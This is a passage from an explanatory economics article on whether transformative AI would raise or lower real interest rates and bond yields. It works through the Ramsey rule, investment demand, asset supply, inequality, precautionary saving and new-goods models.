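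If the logarithm of consumption growth follows a bell curve with mean g and variance Var, the Ramsey rule gains one term:

r = ρ + g/σ − Var/(2σ²)

The last term measures precautionary saving, the extra saving people do because they are unsure of their future income. It is tiny for ordinary fluctuations. If growth typically strays two percentage points from its average and σ = 1, the term lowers the rate by 0.02 percentage points. But the term rises with the square of the uncertainty and falls with the square of σ. If growth typically strays ten points from its average and σ = 0.5, the term lowers the rate by two points.

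The effect also depends on whether the uncertainty lasts. Good and bad years partly cancel out, but an economy whose permanent growth rate turns out to be low falls further behind every year. In the model Andrews and Farboodi use, uncertainty about long-run growth therefore lowers long-term rates in proportion to the number of years over which that growth compounds. In the example of stagnation or 6% growth, a one-year bond would still yield 2.9%, because the two paths hardly separate in one year.

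Chow and colleagues show that news that improves some outcomes and worsens none must raise the rate, even though it also makes outcomes more uncertain, which can lower the rate. A new chance of an AI boom, with everything else unchanged, is an example. The rate can fall only if AI also makes some outcomes worse for people who survive to experience them.

If σ = 1, a 1% chance each year that everybody dies raises the interest rate by about one point, but a 1% chance each year that consumption halves permanently lowers it by about the same amount, because people would then value their savings twice as much. People who fear that AI will kill everyone therefore push bond yields in the opposite direction from people who fear that it will make them much poorer.

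### The benchmark, and a 30-year yield

Chow and colleagues, writing in 2023, illustrate the Ramsey rule with σ = 1 and ρ = 1%. If consumption per person grows by 1% a year, the rule gives a real rate of 2%, close to the rate in rich countries at the time. With growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. With growth of 30%, Tom Davidson's threshold for explosive growth, it is 31%. Real rates had never exceeded 5% in the data for Chow and colleagues' original post. If extinction risk alone were to raise the rate from 3% to 31%, people would have to put that risk at about 24% a year.

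These are rates for a loan made while the boom is under way. A bond bought beforehand covers some years of ordinary growth too. Suppose everyone knows that growth will be 2% for the next twenty years and 30% for the ten after that. Lenders then expect to earn 3% a year for twenty years and 31% a year for ten. A loan repaid in one sum after thirty years has to match the average:

(20 × 3% + 10 × 31%) / 30 = 12.3%

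If growth stayed at 2%, a 30-year real bond would yield 3%. With the boom, it would yield 11.6%, compounding the yearly rates instead of averaging them. People would be about twenty times as rich after thirty years as they are today, so they would pay only around $3.60 now for a promise of $100 then, compared with $41 without the boom.

This loan's yield does not depend on the path of growth. It would be the same whether the boom came in the first ten years or growth ran at a steady 11.3% throughout, because people would be equally rich on the day of repayment. Yields on shorter loans would differ a great deal between the two cases. Chow and colleagues make the same point about whether AI takes off slowly or suddenly, since the yield depends on how much people will be consuming when the bond matures.

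The yield on a 30-year TIPS bond would rise less than the yield on the single-payment loan, because much of the bond's value comes from interest paid during the first twenty years, when the appropriate discount rate is still 3%. If the Treasury sold a new 30-year TIPS at face value in this scenario, it would yield only about 5.8%. Even certainty that explosive growth will begin in twenty years would therefore only roughly double the quoted TIPS yield, although it would quadruple the yield on the single-payment loan.

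Investors are also not certain that the boom will come. If they thought it was only likely, the possibility that it never comes would mostly determine the bond's price, as stagnation did in the earlier example, and the yield would rise much less.

### How much depends on σ

Chow and colleagues report that economists usually choose a σ between 0.2 and 2. Predicted rates vary greatly across this range. In the table, ρ is 1% and there is no uncertainty. The last column shows the yield on the single-payment loan when growth is 2% for twenty years and then 30% for ten.

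| σ | Rate at 2% growth | Rate at 5% growth | Rate at 10% growth | Rate at 30% growth | 30-year yield with late boom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11% | 26% | 51% | 151% | 57.7% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 11% | 21% | 61% | 23.7% |
| 1 | 3% | 6% | 11% | 31% | 12.3% |
| 2 | 2% | 3.5% | 6% | 16% | 6.7% |

The lowest value looks implausible in this simple model because it implies that real rates should already be about 11%. Ordinary uncertainty about growth would reduce that by only about half a percentage point. To bring the figure close to actual rates, people would have to value the future considerably more than the present. Andrews and Farboodi assume σ = 0.5 when they translate changes in yields into changes in beliefs. For an economy growing at 2%, this implies a rate of 5%, which is still above recent yields, so values of one or more fit the level of rates better. But the level is weak evidence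 about σ, since it also depends on ρ and on factors the formula leaves out.

Researchers could instead estimate σ from how people's consumption responds when interest rates change. This is also difficult, because the real rate people expect is hard to observe, and events that move interest rates, such as recessions, also affect consumption directly. Even a perfect estimate would come from economies growing by a few percent a year. To use it for explosive growth, we have to assume that the value of an extra dollar keeps falling at the same pace as people become twenty or a hundred times richer, which nobody has observed.

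Uncertainty about σ does not change the conclusion much if growth reaches 30%. Even with σ = 2, such growth adds 14 percentage points to the interest rate while it lasts. If people are certain it will come, but only in the last 10 of the 30 years, it adds almost 5 points to the 30-year yield.

A milder boom would raise the 30-year yield less. The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think growth of 4–5% a year is a reasonable expectation for the next 10 to 15 years and growth above 10% extremely unlikely. They contrast this with the 10–15% that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has called possible. If consumption grew by 5% a year in only the last ten of the thirty years, this would add one percentage point to the 30-year yield with σ = 1 and half a point with σ = 2. The actual yield moved by more than either amount in 2022 alone.

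### More realistic models

The Ramsey rule describes an economy in which everyone is identical and lives until extinction. Chow and colleagues check whether faster growth still raises interest rates in several more complex models. It does in most of them, though not always for the same reason.

Overlapping-generations models give people ordinary lifespans. In the simplest kind, people work when young and live on their savings when old. If σ = 1, the interest rate is ρ + g plus a term that depends on population growth and capital's share of income. Growth raises the rate mainly by making capital scarce. Each generation saves out of wages it earned before the economy grew, so its savings are small compared with the economy that will use them, and scarce capital earns a higher return. More complicated versions can have several equilibria, which makes their predictions less definite.

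In incomplete-markets models, people cannot fully insure themselves against losing a job or a business. In Iván Werning's version, the formula becomes r = ρ + g/σ − γ, where γ reflects the income risk of whoever is most eager to save. The interest rate is lower at every rate of growth, but an extra point of growth raises it by as much as before. If personal risks vary with the state of the economy, the size of this effect changes, but higher expected aggregate consumption still raises the rate. An AI boom that made individual incomes riskier would also increase γ, which could offset the effect of growth.

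In the utility function above, σ determines both how willing people are to shift spending between years and how much they dislike risk. Another extension, recursive preferences, gives each attitude its own parameter, so it can describe someone who easily tolerates a standard of living that rises over time but hates gambling with it. Chow and colleagues cite work by Flynn, Schmidt and Toda showing that the effect of growth on interest rates still depends on the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, if it is defined suitably for these preferences. Extinction risk has the same effect as before.

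The link between expected growth and interest rates is harder to explain if households are short-sighted. If nobody sees a boom coming, interest rates cannot respond to it. The 2023 draft argues that rates will still respond if only financial markets look ahead, as in a model by Dupraz, Le Bihan and Matheron. Bond traders who expect high short-term rates in the 2040s will sell long bonds today, whatever households believe. But households that never look ahead would go on saving as usual throughout the boom, so something else, such as firms' demand for funds, would have to raise short-term rates then.

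Chow and colleagues are more cautious on this point in their June 2026 version. According to Andrews and Farboodi, its appendix includes models in which higher expected growth could leave real yields flat or even lower them, such as those with short-sighted consumers. The other exceptions are models in which people care mainly about how their consumption compares with their neighbours', or in which a stream of new products keeps extra money valuable however rich people become. Chow and colleagues keep their central argument about growth and extinction, and also recognise that greater uncertainty about consumption can lower rates.

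The argument that extinction risk raises the real rate has fewer exceptions than the argument about growth. In the 2023 draft, the risk raises the rate even where neighbours' consumption or new products cancel the effect of growth, because neither gives people a reason to save for a time when they will be dead. The main requirement is that someone in the market takes the risk seriously.

### Why the relationship can reverse over a business cycle

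In the short run, high interest rates often accompany weak growth, because a central bank can temporarily push the real rate above its usual level. It can do this because prices and wages adjust slowly. If they adjusted instantly, inflation would immediately rise by as much as the nominal rate, and the real rate would not change.

Suppose σ = 1 and ρ = 1%, consumption normally grows by 2%, and the central bank holds the real rate at 5% for a year instead of the usual 3%. Under the Ramsey rule, people will now plan for consumption to grow by 4% over the year. If they expect to be back on their normal path when the year ends, they have to start lower, so they immediately cut their spending by 2%. The higher rate therefore causes a slump, followed by a recovery in which consumption grows faster than usual. Around the time of the increase, high rates will coincide with falling consumption, even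 though households follow the Ramsey rule throughout.

A high interest rate causes a slump only when it is above the neutral rate. If people expected consumption to grow by 4% a year indefinitely, the neutral rate would be 5%, and a central bank that set its rate there would not slow the economy. Since nobody can observe the neutral rate directly, a 5% rate might be a sign of either tight monetary policy or a coming boom.

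Stephen Miran, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, argued in the *Financial Times* that the current high real rates reflect rapid growth to come. The economist Menzie Chinn replied in Econbrowser's *High Real Interest Rates Because of Incipient Rapid Growth?* (2026) that a simple model with slowly adjusting prices clearly links expected growth to real rates, but that a chart from a 2016 study by Hamilton, Harris, Hatzius and West suggests the link may be absent from the data. Chow and colleagues find a positive link when they use longer-term rates and forecasters' growth expectations, which are less exposed to the temporary effects of monetary policy.

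## How demand for investment raises interest rates

The Ramsey rule describes lenders, but the interest rate also depends on borrowers. Firms borrow as long as new equipment earns more than the loan costs. If AI makes equipment more productive, firms will pay higher rates to finance it.

### The return on capital

Suppose a firm can buy a server for $10,000. Servers lose about a quarter of their value each year, and the firm's investors want a 15% return because AI is a risky business. The server therefore has to bring in $4,000 a year, of which $2,500 covers its loss of value and $1,500 goes to the investors. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses these rates for AI equipment. For all other capital, it assumes a 7% annual loss of value and a 5% return, so an ordinary $10,000 machine has to bring in only $1,200 a year.

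The firm puts its first servers to their best uses and stops buying when one more would bring in just $4,000. Economists call the yearly output from one more unit of capital its marginal product, so the firm's condition is

r = marginal product of capital − depreciation

where r is the return investors require and depreciation is the share of capital that wears out each year. If the owners of capital always receive the same share α of output, the marginal product is α × Y/K.

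Annual US output is about 40% of the value of the country's capital stock. If capital receives one-third of that output, its marginal product is 13.3%, and subtracting 5% for depreciation leaves a return of 8.3%. Government bonds yield far less, partly because they are safer and partly because the 8.3% is before tax and includes profits from weak competition.

AI could raise this return in two ways. If the same buildings and machines produce 20% more, the return rises from 8.3% to 11%. If machines also take over enough work to raise capital's share of income from a third to a half, the return reaches 19%. The return would normally then fall as firms built more machines for the same number of workers. But in Trammell and Korinek's model, machines need no workers, so the return stays the same however many machines there are. For example, a machine that produces its own cost in a year and loses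 5% to wear earns 95%.

### How the two conditions fit together

The interest rate has to satisfy both savers and firms. With σ = 1, ρ = 1% and growth of 2% a year, savers require a 3% return. If capital wears out at 5% a year and receives a third of income, firms invest until the capital stock is worth 4.2 years' output, when its return after wear has fallen to 3%. If growth were 5%, savers would require 6%, and firms would stop at 3.0 years' output. In this model, savers determine the long-run rate, and firms adjust the amount of capital until its return matches that rate.

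Firms' demand for investment matters more while the economy is adjusting. Suppose AI raises output by 20% once and growth then returns to normal. The existing capital is now worth only 3.5 years' output, so its return jumps from 3% to 4.6%. At that rate people postpone some spending, and their consumption grows by 3.6% a year instead of 2%. The saving pays for new capital, which gradually brings the return back to 3%. Philip Lane, a member of the European Central Bank's executive board, likewise wrote in *AI and monetary policy* (2026) that the neutral rate eventually falls back if AI raises only the level of productivity, but stays higher if AI permanently speeds up innovation.

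How far the rate rises depends on how strongly saving and investment respond to it. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), the increase equals the extra capital that firms want at the old rate, divided by the combined response of saving and investment to a higher rate. When σ = 1 in that model, saving does not respond, so the rate has to rise until firms give up enough projects for investment to match saving.

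### When investment rises before output

A data centre uses steel, chips and labour during construction but produces nothing until it opens. Suppose an economy produces 100, consumes 80 and invests 20, and its firms now want to invest 22. Unless foreigners lend the difference, households must consume less or other firms must cancel projects.

If households make the whole adjustment, consumption falls by 2.5%. If it then recovers a year later, expected consumption growth over that year is about 2.5 percentage points higher, and with σ = 1 the one-year interest rate rises by the same amount. Averaged over a 30-year loan, the rise is less than 0.1 percentage points a year. So in the Ramsey model, a construction boom hardly moves the 30-year rate unless people also expect the data centres to make them richer.

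So far, lower investment elsewhere has offset much of the rise in AI investment. In *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, Horwich (2026) reports that capital spending by the five largest data-centre investors is on course to approach $1 trillion in 2027, up from $200 billion in 2024. That is large relative to total US private investment of about $5.5 trillion, but total investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018 because housing investment has fallen.

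The firms' condition helps to explain why housing investment falls first. When investors require a return one percentage point higher, a server has to bring in 2.5% more, but a machine with 7% wear has to bring in 8% more. Houses wear out even more slowly, so higher rates hurt them most. Flat total investment is therefore consistent with strong demand from AI firms, but it does not prove that AI pushed rates up. The Federal Reserve was also holding rates high to fight inflation, and that alone would have reduced homebuilding.

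Economists at the Minneapolis Fed gave Horwich two further reasons to expect modest effects for now. Cristina Arellano pointed out that technology makes up about 15% of US output but only 7% of consumption, and that consumption matters more for the neutral rate. Alisdair McKay doubted that many households connect a richer economy with being richer themselves. McKay did see an effect through share prices, which had risen 80% since the release of ChatGPT. McKay estimated that people spend about three cents of each extra dollar of stock wealth, which adds between 0.5% and 1% of GDP to consumption each year.

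*From Servers to Rates* (Melina and Villa, 2025) estimates these effects with a model of the US economy, fitted to data from 1980 to 2024, that treats computing equipment and software as a separate kind of capital. When firms get better at turning technology spending into usable equipment and software, output and inflation both rise, as they would after an increase in demand. The neutral rate falls at first because households in the model save more, then rises above its starting point. Over five years of growing AI investment, it rises by up to 0.7 percentage points. The increase is largest if the technology makes workers more valuable, since wages and consumption then rise too.

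### Cowen's forecast of a long rise

In a Bloomberg column excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Will strong AI raise or lower interest rates?* (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen predicted that AI would push real rates up "for a considerable period of time." Real rates had fallen for about four decades, and the usual expectation was that they would keep falling because richer societies have more to save and lending becomes safer.

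Cowen thought spending on capital would outweigh these forces. AI needs chips and power stations, and the discoveries it makes possible would need investment too. If AI made desalination cheap, for example, developers could build across the deserts of California and Saudi Arabia. Artificial general intelligence would be like adding billions of workers to the world economy, and might raise investment by 5% of US GDP or more. Saving would not keep up, because ageing societies are spending their wealth. After several decades, AI would have made people rich enough to rebuild savings, and rates would come down again.

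This resembles the one-off jump in productivity, where capital earns a high return until people have built enough of it. Cowen called the argument "more a guess than a prediction" and did not say how far rates would rise. Some of this investment has already happened. By Wachter and Wachter's figures, capital spending by the five big technology firms equaled 0.6% of US GDP in 2022 and should reach 2.4% in 2026, although some of that money is spent abroad. Reuters has since quoted the Institute of International Finance, an association of financial firms, and the bank Barclays as also expecting AI investment to raise the neutral rate.

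### The race between asset supply and asset demand

Cowen's argument is about yearly flows of saving and investment. Auclert, Malmberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Race Between Asset Supply and Asset Demand*, look instead at the total stock of wealth. Asset demand is the amount of wealth that households and foreigners want to hold in the United States. Asset supply is the value of everything they can hold, which consists of government debt, firms' capital and the market value of firms' future profits and rents. (A firm that demands funds is supplying an asset, so a data-centre boom counts as an increase in supply.) If supply grows faster than demand at the current rate of return, the return has to rise until people are willing to hold all of it:

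change in r = (% change in supply − % change in demand) / (20.1 + 7.6)

If the return rises by one percentage point, asset supply falls by about 20%, because firms build less and future profits are worth less today. Asset demand rises by about 7.6%.

US assets were worth 637% of GDP in 2024. If firms added data centres worth 30% of GDP, or more than $9 trillion, the formula implies that the supply of assets would grow by 4.7% and the average return would rise by about 0.17 percentage points. This rise is small, but it is larger than the Ramsey model gives for a temporary surge, because investors must still hold the data centres after construction ends.

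Expected profits could raise interest rates more than construction does. Higher mark-ups and rents raised asset supply by 171% of GDP between 1950 and 2024, which on its own would have raised the return by 1.2 percentage points. Similarly, if investors expect AI companies to earn enormous profits, those companies' shares will rise in value and add to the wealth that somebody must hold, even if the companies build very little.

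Faster growth raises the return by increasing the supply of assets and reducing demand for them. Supply increases because future profits become more valuable. Demand falls relative to GDP because the young become richer relative to the old, who own most of the wealth. Auclert and colleagues estimate that losing one point of productivity growth increases households' demand for assets by about 14%. Gaining a point should therefore lower demand by a similar amount, which would raise the return by nearly half a point before counting the effect on supply. Since 1950, slower productivity growth has lowered the return by 1.25 points, a little over half of it through asset demand. Auclert and colleagues also consider a future where productivity grows by 3% a year, possibly because of AI, and find that interest rates rise.

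These estimates assume that faster growth gives each new generation a higher income without making anyone's own income rise faster over their life. The assumption suits gradual change better than an AI boom in the 2030s, which would affect people mid-career. People who expected the boom would save less beforehand. Auclert and colleagues calculate that this response could in principle more than quadruple the effect of growth on asset demand.

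Their results contradict Cowen on ageing. Older Americans own far more than younger ones and spend it slowly, so an ageing population wants to hold more wealth. Ageing alone should raise asset demand by another 220% of GDP by 2100. Ageing and the delayed effects of past inequality would together lower the average return by about 1.2 percentage points.

Ageing also increases public debt, through pensions and medical care, and more debt raises interest rates. If taxes and benefits stay as they are, the US government's debt will grow by roughly 500% of GDP by 2100. Ignoring the tax rises eventually needed to stabilise the debt, the growing demand for wealth could absorb the increase until about 2075, well after a 30-year bond bought today would mature. But this result assumes that debt has a weak effect on rates. In the basic model, each additional 1% of GDP in debt adds only 0.57 basis points,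 while the Congressional Budget Office, which makes forecasts for the US Congress, assumes two. The model also compares long-run states of the economy and leaves out the path between them, so it is a poor guide to yields over a year or two.

### Saving to own a share of AI's labour

Investment can boom even if machines don't become more productive. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that buy capital because they expect capital holdings to determine who owns the AI workers.

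Transformative AI arrives at an unknown date in this model. Productivity growth then jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year, and AI replaces all human labour. The total amount of labour does not change, but the wages now go to whoever controls the AI, and each household's share depends on the capital it owns on the day AI arrives:

household's share ∝ (household's capital / average capital)^λ

If λ = 0, every household gets an equal share of AI labour, and the model reduces to Chow and colleagues' growth case. If λ = 1, a household with 10% more capital than average gets 10% more AI labour than average. If λ = 2, it gets 21% more.

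Capital therefore earns its owner an ordinary return and a chance at future wages, while a bond earns only interest. Suppose machines earn 3% a year after depreciation, and owning $100 of them for a year also brings a claim on AI wages worth $9. If the interest rate were 3%, investors would want to borrow and buy machines rather than lend, which would push the rate up to about 12%.

When everyone buys more machines, the return on each machine falls, but the claim on AI wages keeps the interest rate high. No household gets ahead, because all of them have saved more, and Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma. Households begin by saving about 80% of output. They consume so little now that they expect to consume much more a year later, which is why the savers' condition can hold at such high rates.

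Maresca tried two sets of beliefs about when AI will arrive, one from the researcher Ajeya Cotra and one from the forecasting site Metaculus, which puts more weight on the next few years. The initial interest rates are:

| λ | One-year rate (Cotra) | 30-year rate (Cotra) | One-year rate (Metaculus) | 30-year rate (Metaculus) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% | 7.2% | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| 1 | 9.9% | 12.2% | 16.3% | 12.5% |
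| 2 | 10.5% | 12.9% | 17.7% | 14.1% |
| 4 | 10.9% | 13.3% | 18.5% | 15.4% |

With equal shares, the prospect of AI hardly affects the one-year rate, because AI will probably not arrive within the year. When capital determines the shares, even the one-year rate rises to between 10% and 16%. Raising λ above 1 makes the competition fiercer but increases the rate comparatively little.

The size of these effects depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that the supply of AI labour is fixed. If people could build more of it, saving would create new AI workers as well as moving existing ones between owners, and households would have less reason to compete for them. Maresca mentions this but leaves it to future work. The second is that only capital counts towards a household's share. If bonds counted equally, households would not give up any of their share by lending, and the extra saving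 would lower both the interest rate and the return on capital. Maresca's own 2026 model, in which the safe rate falls almost to zero, shows how much can depend on such choices.

Maresca calls the predicted saving rates extreme, and households are not saving that much. Horwich reports that the US personal saving rate has generally fallen since AI became widely known and is now near historic lows. Technology companies look more like the households in the model, since each is spending heavily to avoid being left behind.

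### What five companies' spending implies

Wachter and Wachter use this corporate spending to work out how much growth the companies must expect. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together spent $155 billion on capital in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. Forecasts for 2026 total $755 billion, and Wachter and Wachter estimate $1,090 billion for 2027. Unless these firms expect to lose money, they must expect their equipment to become much more productive.

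The calculation starts from the firms' condition. At a given required return, the amount of capital a firm wants is proportional to its productivity, so if productivity doubles, it wants twice as much capital. Wachter and Wachter assume that the $155 billion spent in 2022 only replaced equipment that had worn out. At 25% wear a year, the firms then owned $620 billion of capital. Spending from 2024 to 2027 comes to $2,452 billion, which has to pay for expanding the stock and for replacing worn-out equipment throughout. If X is the factor by which productivity and the desired stock rise, then

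2,452 = 620 × (0.25 + (X − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × X)

The terms in brackets are the first year's wear, the expansion, and three years of wear on the larger stock. The solution is X = 2.7, so the firms are spending as if AI had made their sector 2.7 times as productive. The estimate depends heavily on spending in 2027, for which none of the five firms has issued formal guidance. If spending that year only matched the 2026 forecast, X would be 2.4.

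AI was only about 3% of the economy before the boom, so this jump adds 5% to GDP. Wachter and Wachter suppose that another jump of the same size might come in 2029, and another in 2030, each with a probability of 50%. The last column of the table gives the safe interest rate afterwards for fairly cautious investors (a risk aversion of 3, with σ = 1). Without AI, that rate would be 3.6%.

| Further jumps by 2030 | Probability | GDP added by AI by 2030 | AI's share of output | Safe real rate |
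|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% | 3.8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% | 4.0% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% | 4.2% |

Only the first jump comes from the investment data. Wachter and Wachter set the probability of a jump at 50% because that is the point of greatest uncertainty, so the spending is not evidence that GDP will rise by 58%, or even by 20%.

Wachter and Wachter put the chance of another jump after 2030 at 4% a year, which would make the AI sector grow by about 7% a year on average. They derived this growth rate from share prices. They took investors' required real return to be about 8%, which is the 30-year TIPS yield of 2.7% plus 5% for risk. Dividends on the S&P 500 were about 1% of the index's value in May 2026, which leaves about 7% for expected dividend growth. Because the TIPS yield is one of the inputs, this figure can't be used as an independent check on growth estimates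 based on that yield.

The spending shows at most what managers believe, and they may be wrong, as telecoms companies were when they laid far too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. AI firms may also be overbuilding because each hopes to win a market that cannot support them all. Wachter and Wachter test this by treating each company as though it expected to be the only survivor. The jump in productivity that each company would have to expect to justify its spending still ranges from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle. The calculation could also understate what companies expect, because cautious managers, or firms protecting a monopoly, might invest less than their beliefs would justify.

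Although growth could be very fast, the safe rate rises by only 0.2 to 0.6 points in the table, because uncertainty about the jumps makes safe bonds more attractive. Shares pay off mainly in a boom, when people are already rich, so investors require a higher return to hold them. In the limiting case where AI makes up the whole economy, a risk aversion of 3 leaves the safe rate at 4.2% but raises the extra return on shares from 0.4% to 3.5%. With a risk aversion of 1, the safe rate would reach 5.9%. AI companies could therefore earn and pay very high returns while government bonds yield only slightly more than before.

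Government bond yields might not rise by the full amount. Faster growth would make the US debt easier to repay, and Wachter and Wachter estimate that the lower risk of default could take 20 to 40 basis points off the rise in Treasury yields.

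## How AI could lower interest rates or leave them unchanged

In most of the models so far, very capable AI raises the safe interest rate, even if only by half a percentage point. In other models, the rate falls or growth has no effect on it. Most of these drop the assumption that today's lenders will have less use for the money in a richer future.

### Unequal gains

The Ramsey rule uses one growth rate for everybody. Suppose instead that Anna owns shares in AI companies and expects her consumption to grow by 15% a year, while Ben lives on his wages and expects his to shrink by 2% a year. With σ = 1 and ρ = 1%, Anna would lend only at 16% or more, but Ben would lend at rates as low as −1%. If they can trade freely, Anna borrows from Ben, who ends up holding the safe bonds because he values them more. The market rate settles between their two rates, depending on how much each can lend or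 borrow.

In Maresca's 2026 model, some people own shares, while others depend on wages and have no access to shares. AI automates most human labour, and growth rises from 2% to 11% a year. The wage earners save more "in a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power," Maresca explains (quoted in Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher*). All their saving goes into safe lending, which pushes the safe rate down to almost zero, whereas the Ramsey rule with σ = 1 would give 12%.

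If shareholders in this economy borrowed at almost no cost to buy more shares, they would push the safe rate back up. But according to the abstract on Marginal Revolution, the extra return on shares over the safe rate rises from 6% to over 20%. A gap that wide can last only if shareholders can't borrow more or think it's too risky.

Maresca finds that bond yields fall only a little at every maturity, even if firms adopt AI very quickly. Even a fall in the safe rate to zero would be small compared with the rise the Ramsey rule predicts. If everyone knew that the safe rate would drop from 2% to zero in ten years, the yield on a 30-year loan repaid in one sum would fall by 1.3 points, whereas it would rise by 6.7 points if they knew the safe rate would instead rise to 12%.

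In Maresca's 2025 model, by contrast, one-year rates rose to between 10% and 16%. Maresca says the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities." They differ mainly in which assets worried savers can buy. In the earlier model, savers buy capital to secure a share of AI labour, while in the later one, workers can buy only bonds.

The share-price model in *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) can be used to work out how much this matters. (Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write most of the paper.) In its main example, a sudden leap in AI raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household consumes 25% less. The household cannot fully protect itself, because founders and early investors hold much of the valuable AI equity privately. With a risk aversion of 4, an extra dollar is worth 3.2 times as much to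 the household after the leap as before. Under the formula, a 1% chance of the leap each year lowers the safe rate by 2.1 points. If the household instead kept its share and consumed 50% more, the same chance would raise the rate by 0.8 points.

People who own no shares usually have few other savings, which limits how far they can push down the yield on trillions of dollars of government debt. Chow and colleagues' reply about inequality, that wealthy investors dominate asset prices, applies here too. Share prices also fit Maresca's outcome poorly. To return 20% a year in an economy growing by 11%, shares would have to pay annual dividends of about 9% of their price. American shares pay about 1%, so investors either do not expect this outcome soon or expect dividends to grow much faster than the economy before it arrives.

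The faster the economy grows, the faster workers' share of it must shrink for them to end up poorer. When the economy grows by 11% a year, Ben's consumption falls only if his share of the total shrinks by more than 10% a year. At 30% growth, his share has to shrink by more than 23% a year. Chen's paper says that after explosive growth, even very wasteful government transfers could make up for what people like Ben had lost. The safe rate would therefore stay low during explosive growth only if wages collapsed and governments did little to share the gains.

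### Gains that go to wealthy savers

Interest rates could fall even if workers gain from AI. In the model of Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, wages end up higher, but the owners of capital gain more, and they save a larger part of what they gain because they enjoy owning wealth for its own sake. Once the economy has settled down, the interest rate is

r = ρ / (1 + θW)

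where W is the capital owners' wealth and θ measures how much they enjoy having it. If ρ is 4% and θW is 1, the rate is 2%. If their wealth then doubles, the rate falls to 1.3%, and if it quadruples, to 0.8%.

AI increases this wealth because a data centre can do work that people used to do, and its owner receives the income from that work. Workers' share of income falls, but their wages don't fall because firms also buy more ordinary equipment for them to use.

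In Caballero's model, the interest rate falls below its old level only after a boom that raises it. The economy can settle with either little AI capital or a lot, and it moves from the first state to the second only if investors overestimate the returns for long enough. Their optimism raises the price of capital, so firms build more of it. Capital owners postpone consumption to pay for the construction, and the interest rate rises. If disappointing results end the optimism too soon, prices crash and the economy gradually returns to its original state. If the optimism ends after firms have built past a certain threshold, prices still fall, but the capital remains and the interest rate settles below its old level.

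A 30-year bond sold at the start would cover both periods. If the boom raised the interest rate by one percentage point for ten years and the aftermath lowered it by half a point for twenty, the bond's yield would not change. These numbers are illustrative, and Caballero did not fit the model to data, so it provides no estimate of how far rates would move. The mechanism does have some precedent. Harvard Magazine's *The Saving Glut of the Rich* discusses whether saving by wealthy Americans helped cause nearly two decades of low interest rates.

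More saving lowers the interest rate only if additional capital earns less than existing capital. This eventually happens in Caballero's model because data, power and firms' ability to reorganise limit how much AI firms can use. It never happens in Trammell and Korinek's model, so extra saving by the rich would speed up growth without lowering the interest rate. Caballero's mechanism therefore applies better to an AI boom that ends than to explosive growth.

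### Fear of losing work

People may also save more because they fear AI will take their jobs. PIMCO, a large bond fund manager, argues that such precautionary saving would increase demand for safe assets and could lower the neutral rate even if AI raised growth. It contrasts this with the late-1990s technology boom, which mostly made workers more productive and raised incomes widely.

A higher risk of job loss could lower the interest rate substantially. Suppose AI raises a worker's annual chance of losing their job from 1% to 3%, and workers who lose their jobs have to live on 30% less from then on. If everyone faces this risk and nobody can insure against it, the interest rate falls by about 0.9 points with σ = 1, and by 2 points with σ = 0.5. With σ = 1, consumption growth would have to rise by about 0.9 points to cancel the fall.

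The effect on a 30-year yield depends on whether the loss is permanent and how long the risk stays high. A worker who expects to be unemployed for a year and then find a similar job has good reason to save for that year, but not to pay more for a bond that matures in the 2050s. If the risk is higher for only ten of the thirty years, the yield on a single-payment loan falls a third as much as it would if the risk were higher throughout.

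The model of Auclert and colleagues suggests a smaller effect. In it, the return on assets balances the supply of assets against the wealth people want to hold. If frightened households saved an extra 5% of GDP every year for ten years, they would want to hold about 8% more assets, and the average return would fall by roughly 0.3 percentage points. The safe rate could fall more than that if they wanted only safe assets.

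The falling US saving rate gives little sign so far that fear of job loss is making people save more. Cristina Arellano of the Minneapolis Fed thinks AI pushes up neutral rates in the short and medium run. Fear of job loss may still be keeping rates lower than they would otherwise be, and saving could increase quickly if layoffs became common.

Explosive growth would not necessarily remove this fear. The economy could easily afford to support everyone who lost their job, but workers would keep saving until they were confident they would receive that support.

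### New and better goods

People may still value extra money highly when they are rich if there are better things to buy. In the essay that Marginal Revolution excerpted, Nicholas Decker imagines goods that get much better without changing in price. A dollar would then buy more enjoyment in the future than it does today, so people would want to save more, and the approach of artificial general intelligence could lower interest rates.

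This does not follow for every kind of improvement. Suppose everything becomes twice as good at the same price, and people value this as much as having twice as many goods. Each dollar then buys twice as much, but people have less need for more. If σ = 1, the two effects cancel and an extra dollar is worth the same as before. If σ = 0.5, it is worth half as much. It becomes more valuable only if σ is above one. Inflation-protected bonds will also pay out fewer dollars if statisticians count the improvement as a fall in prices.

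Decker's argument works better for goods that are entirely new. In the talk *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell describes a society whose only consumption good is horses. A family with fifty horses has little use for another one, but would have plenty of use for extra money if someone invented antibiotics or the cinema. According to the abstract of Trammell's 2023 paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023), people can tire of today's goods very quickly and still save a lot, because extra consumption will be worth more to them once new products are available. *New goods and asset prices* (Scanlon 2019) likewise finds that growth in the number of product groups lowers the safe rate.

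To see how large this effect could be, suppose that all kinds of goods are equally attractive and people divide their spending evenly among them. The value of an extra dollar then depends on how much people already spend on each kind. If the number of kinds grows at rate n, the Ramsey rule becomes

r = ρ + (g − n)/σ

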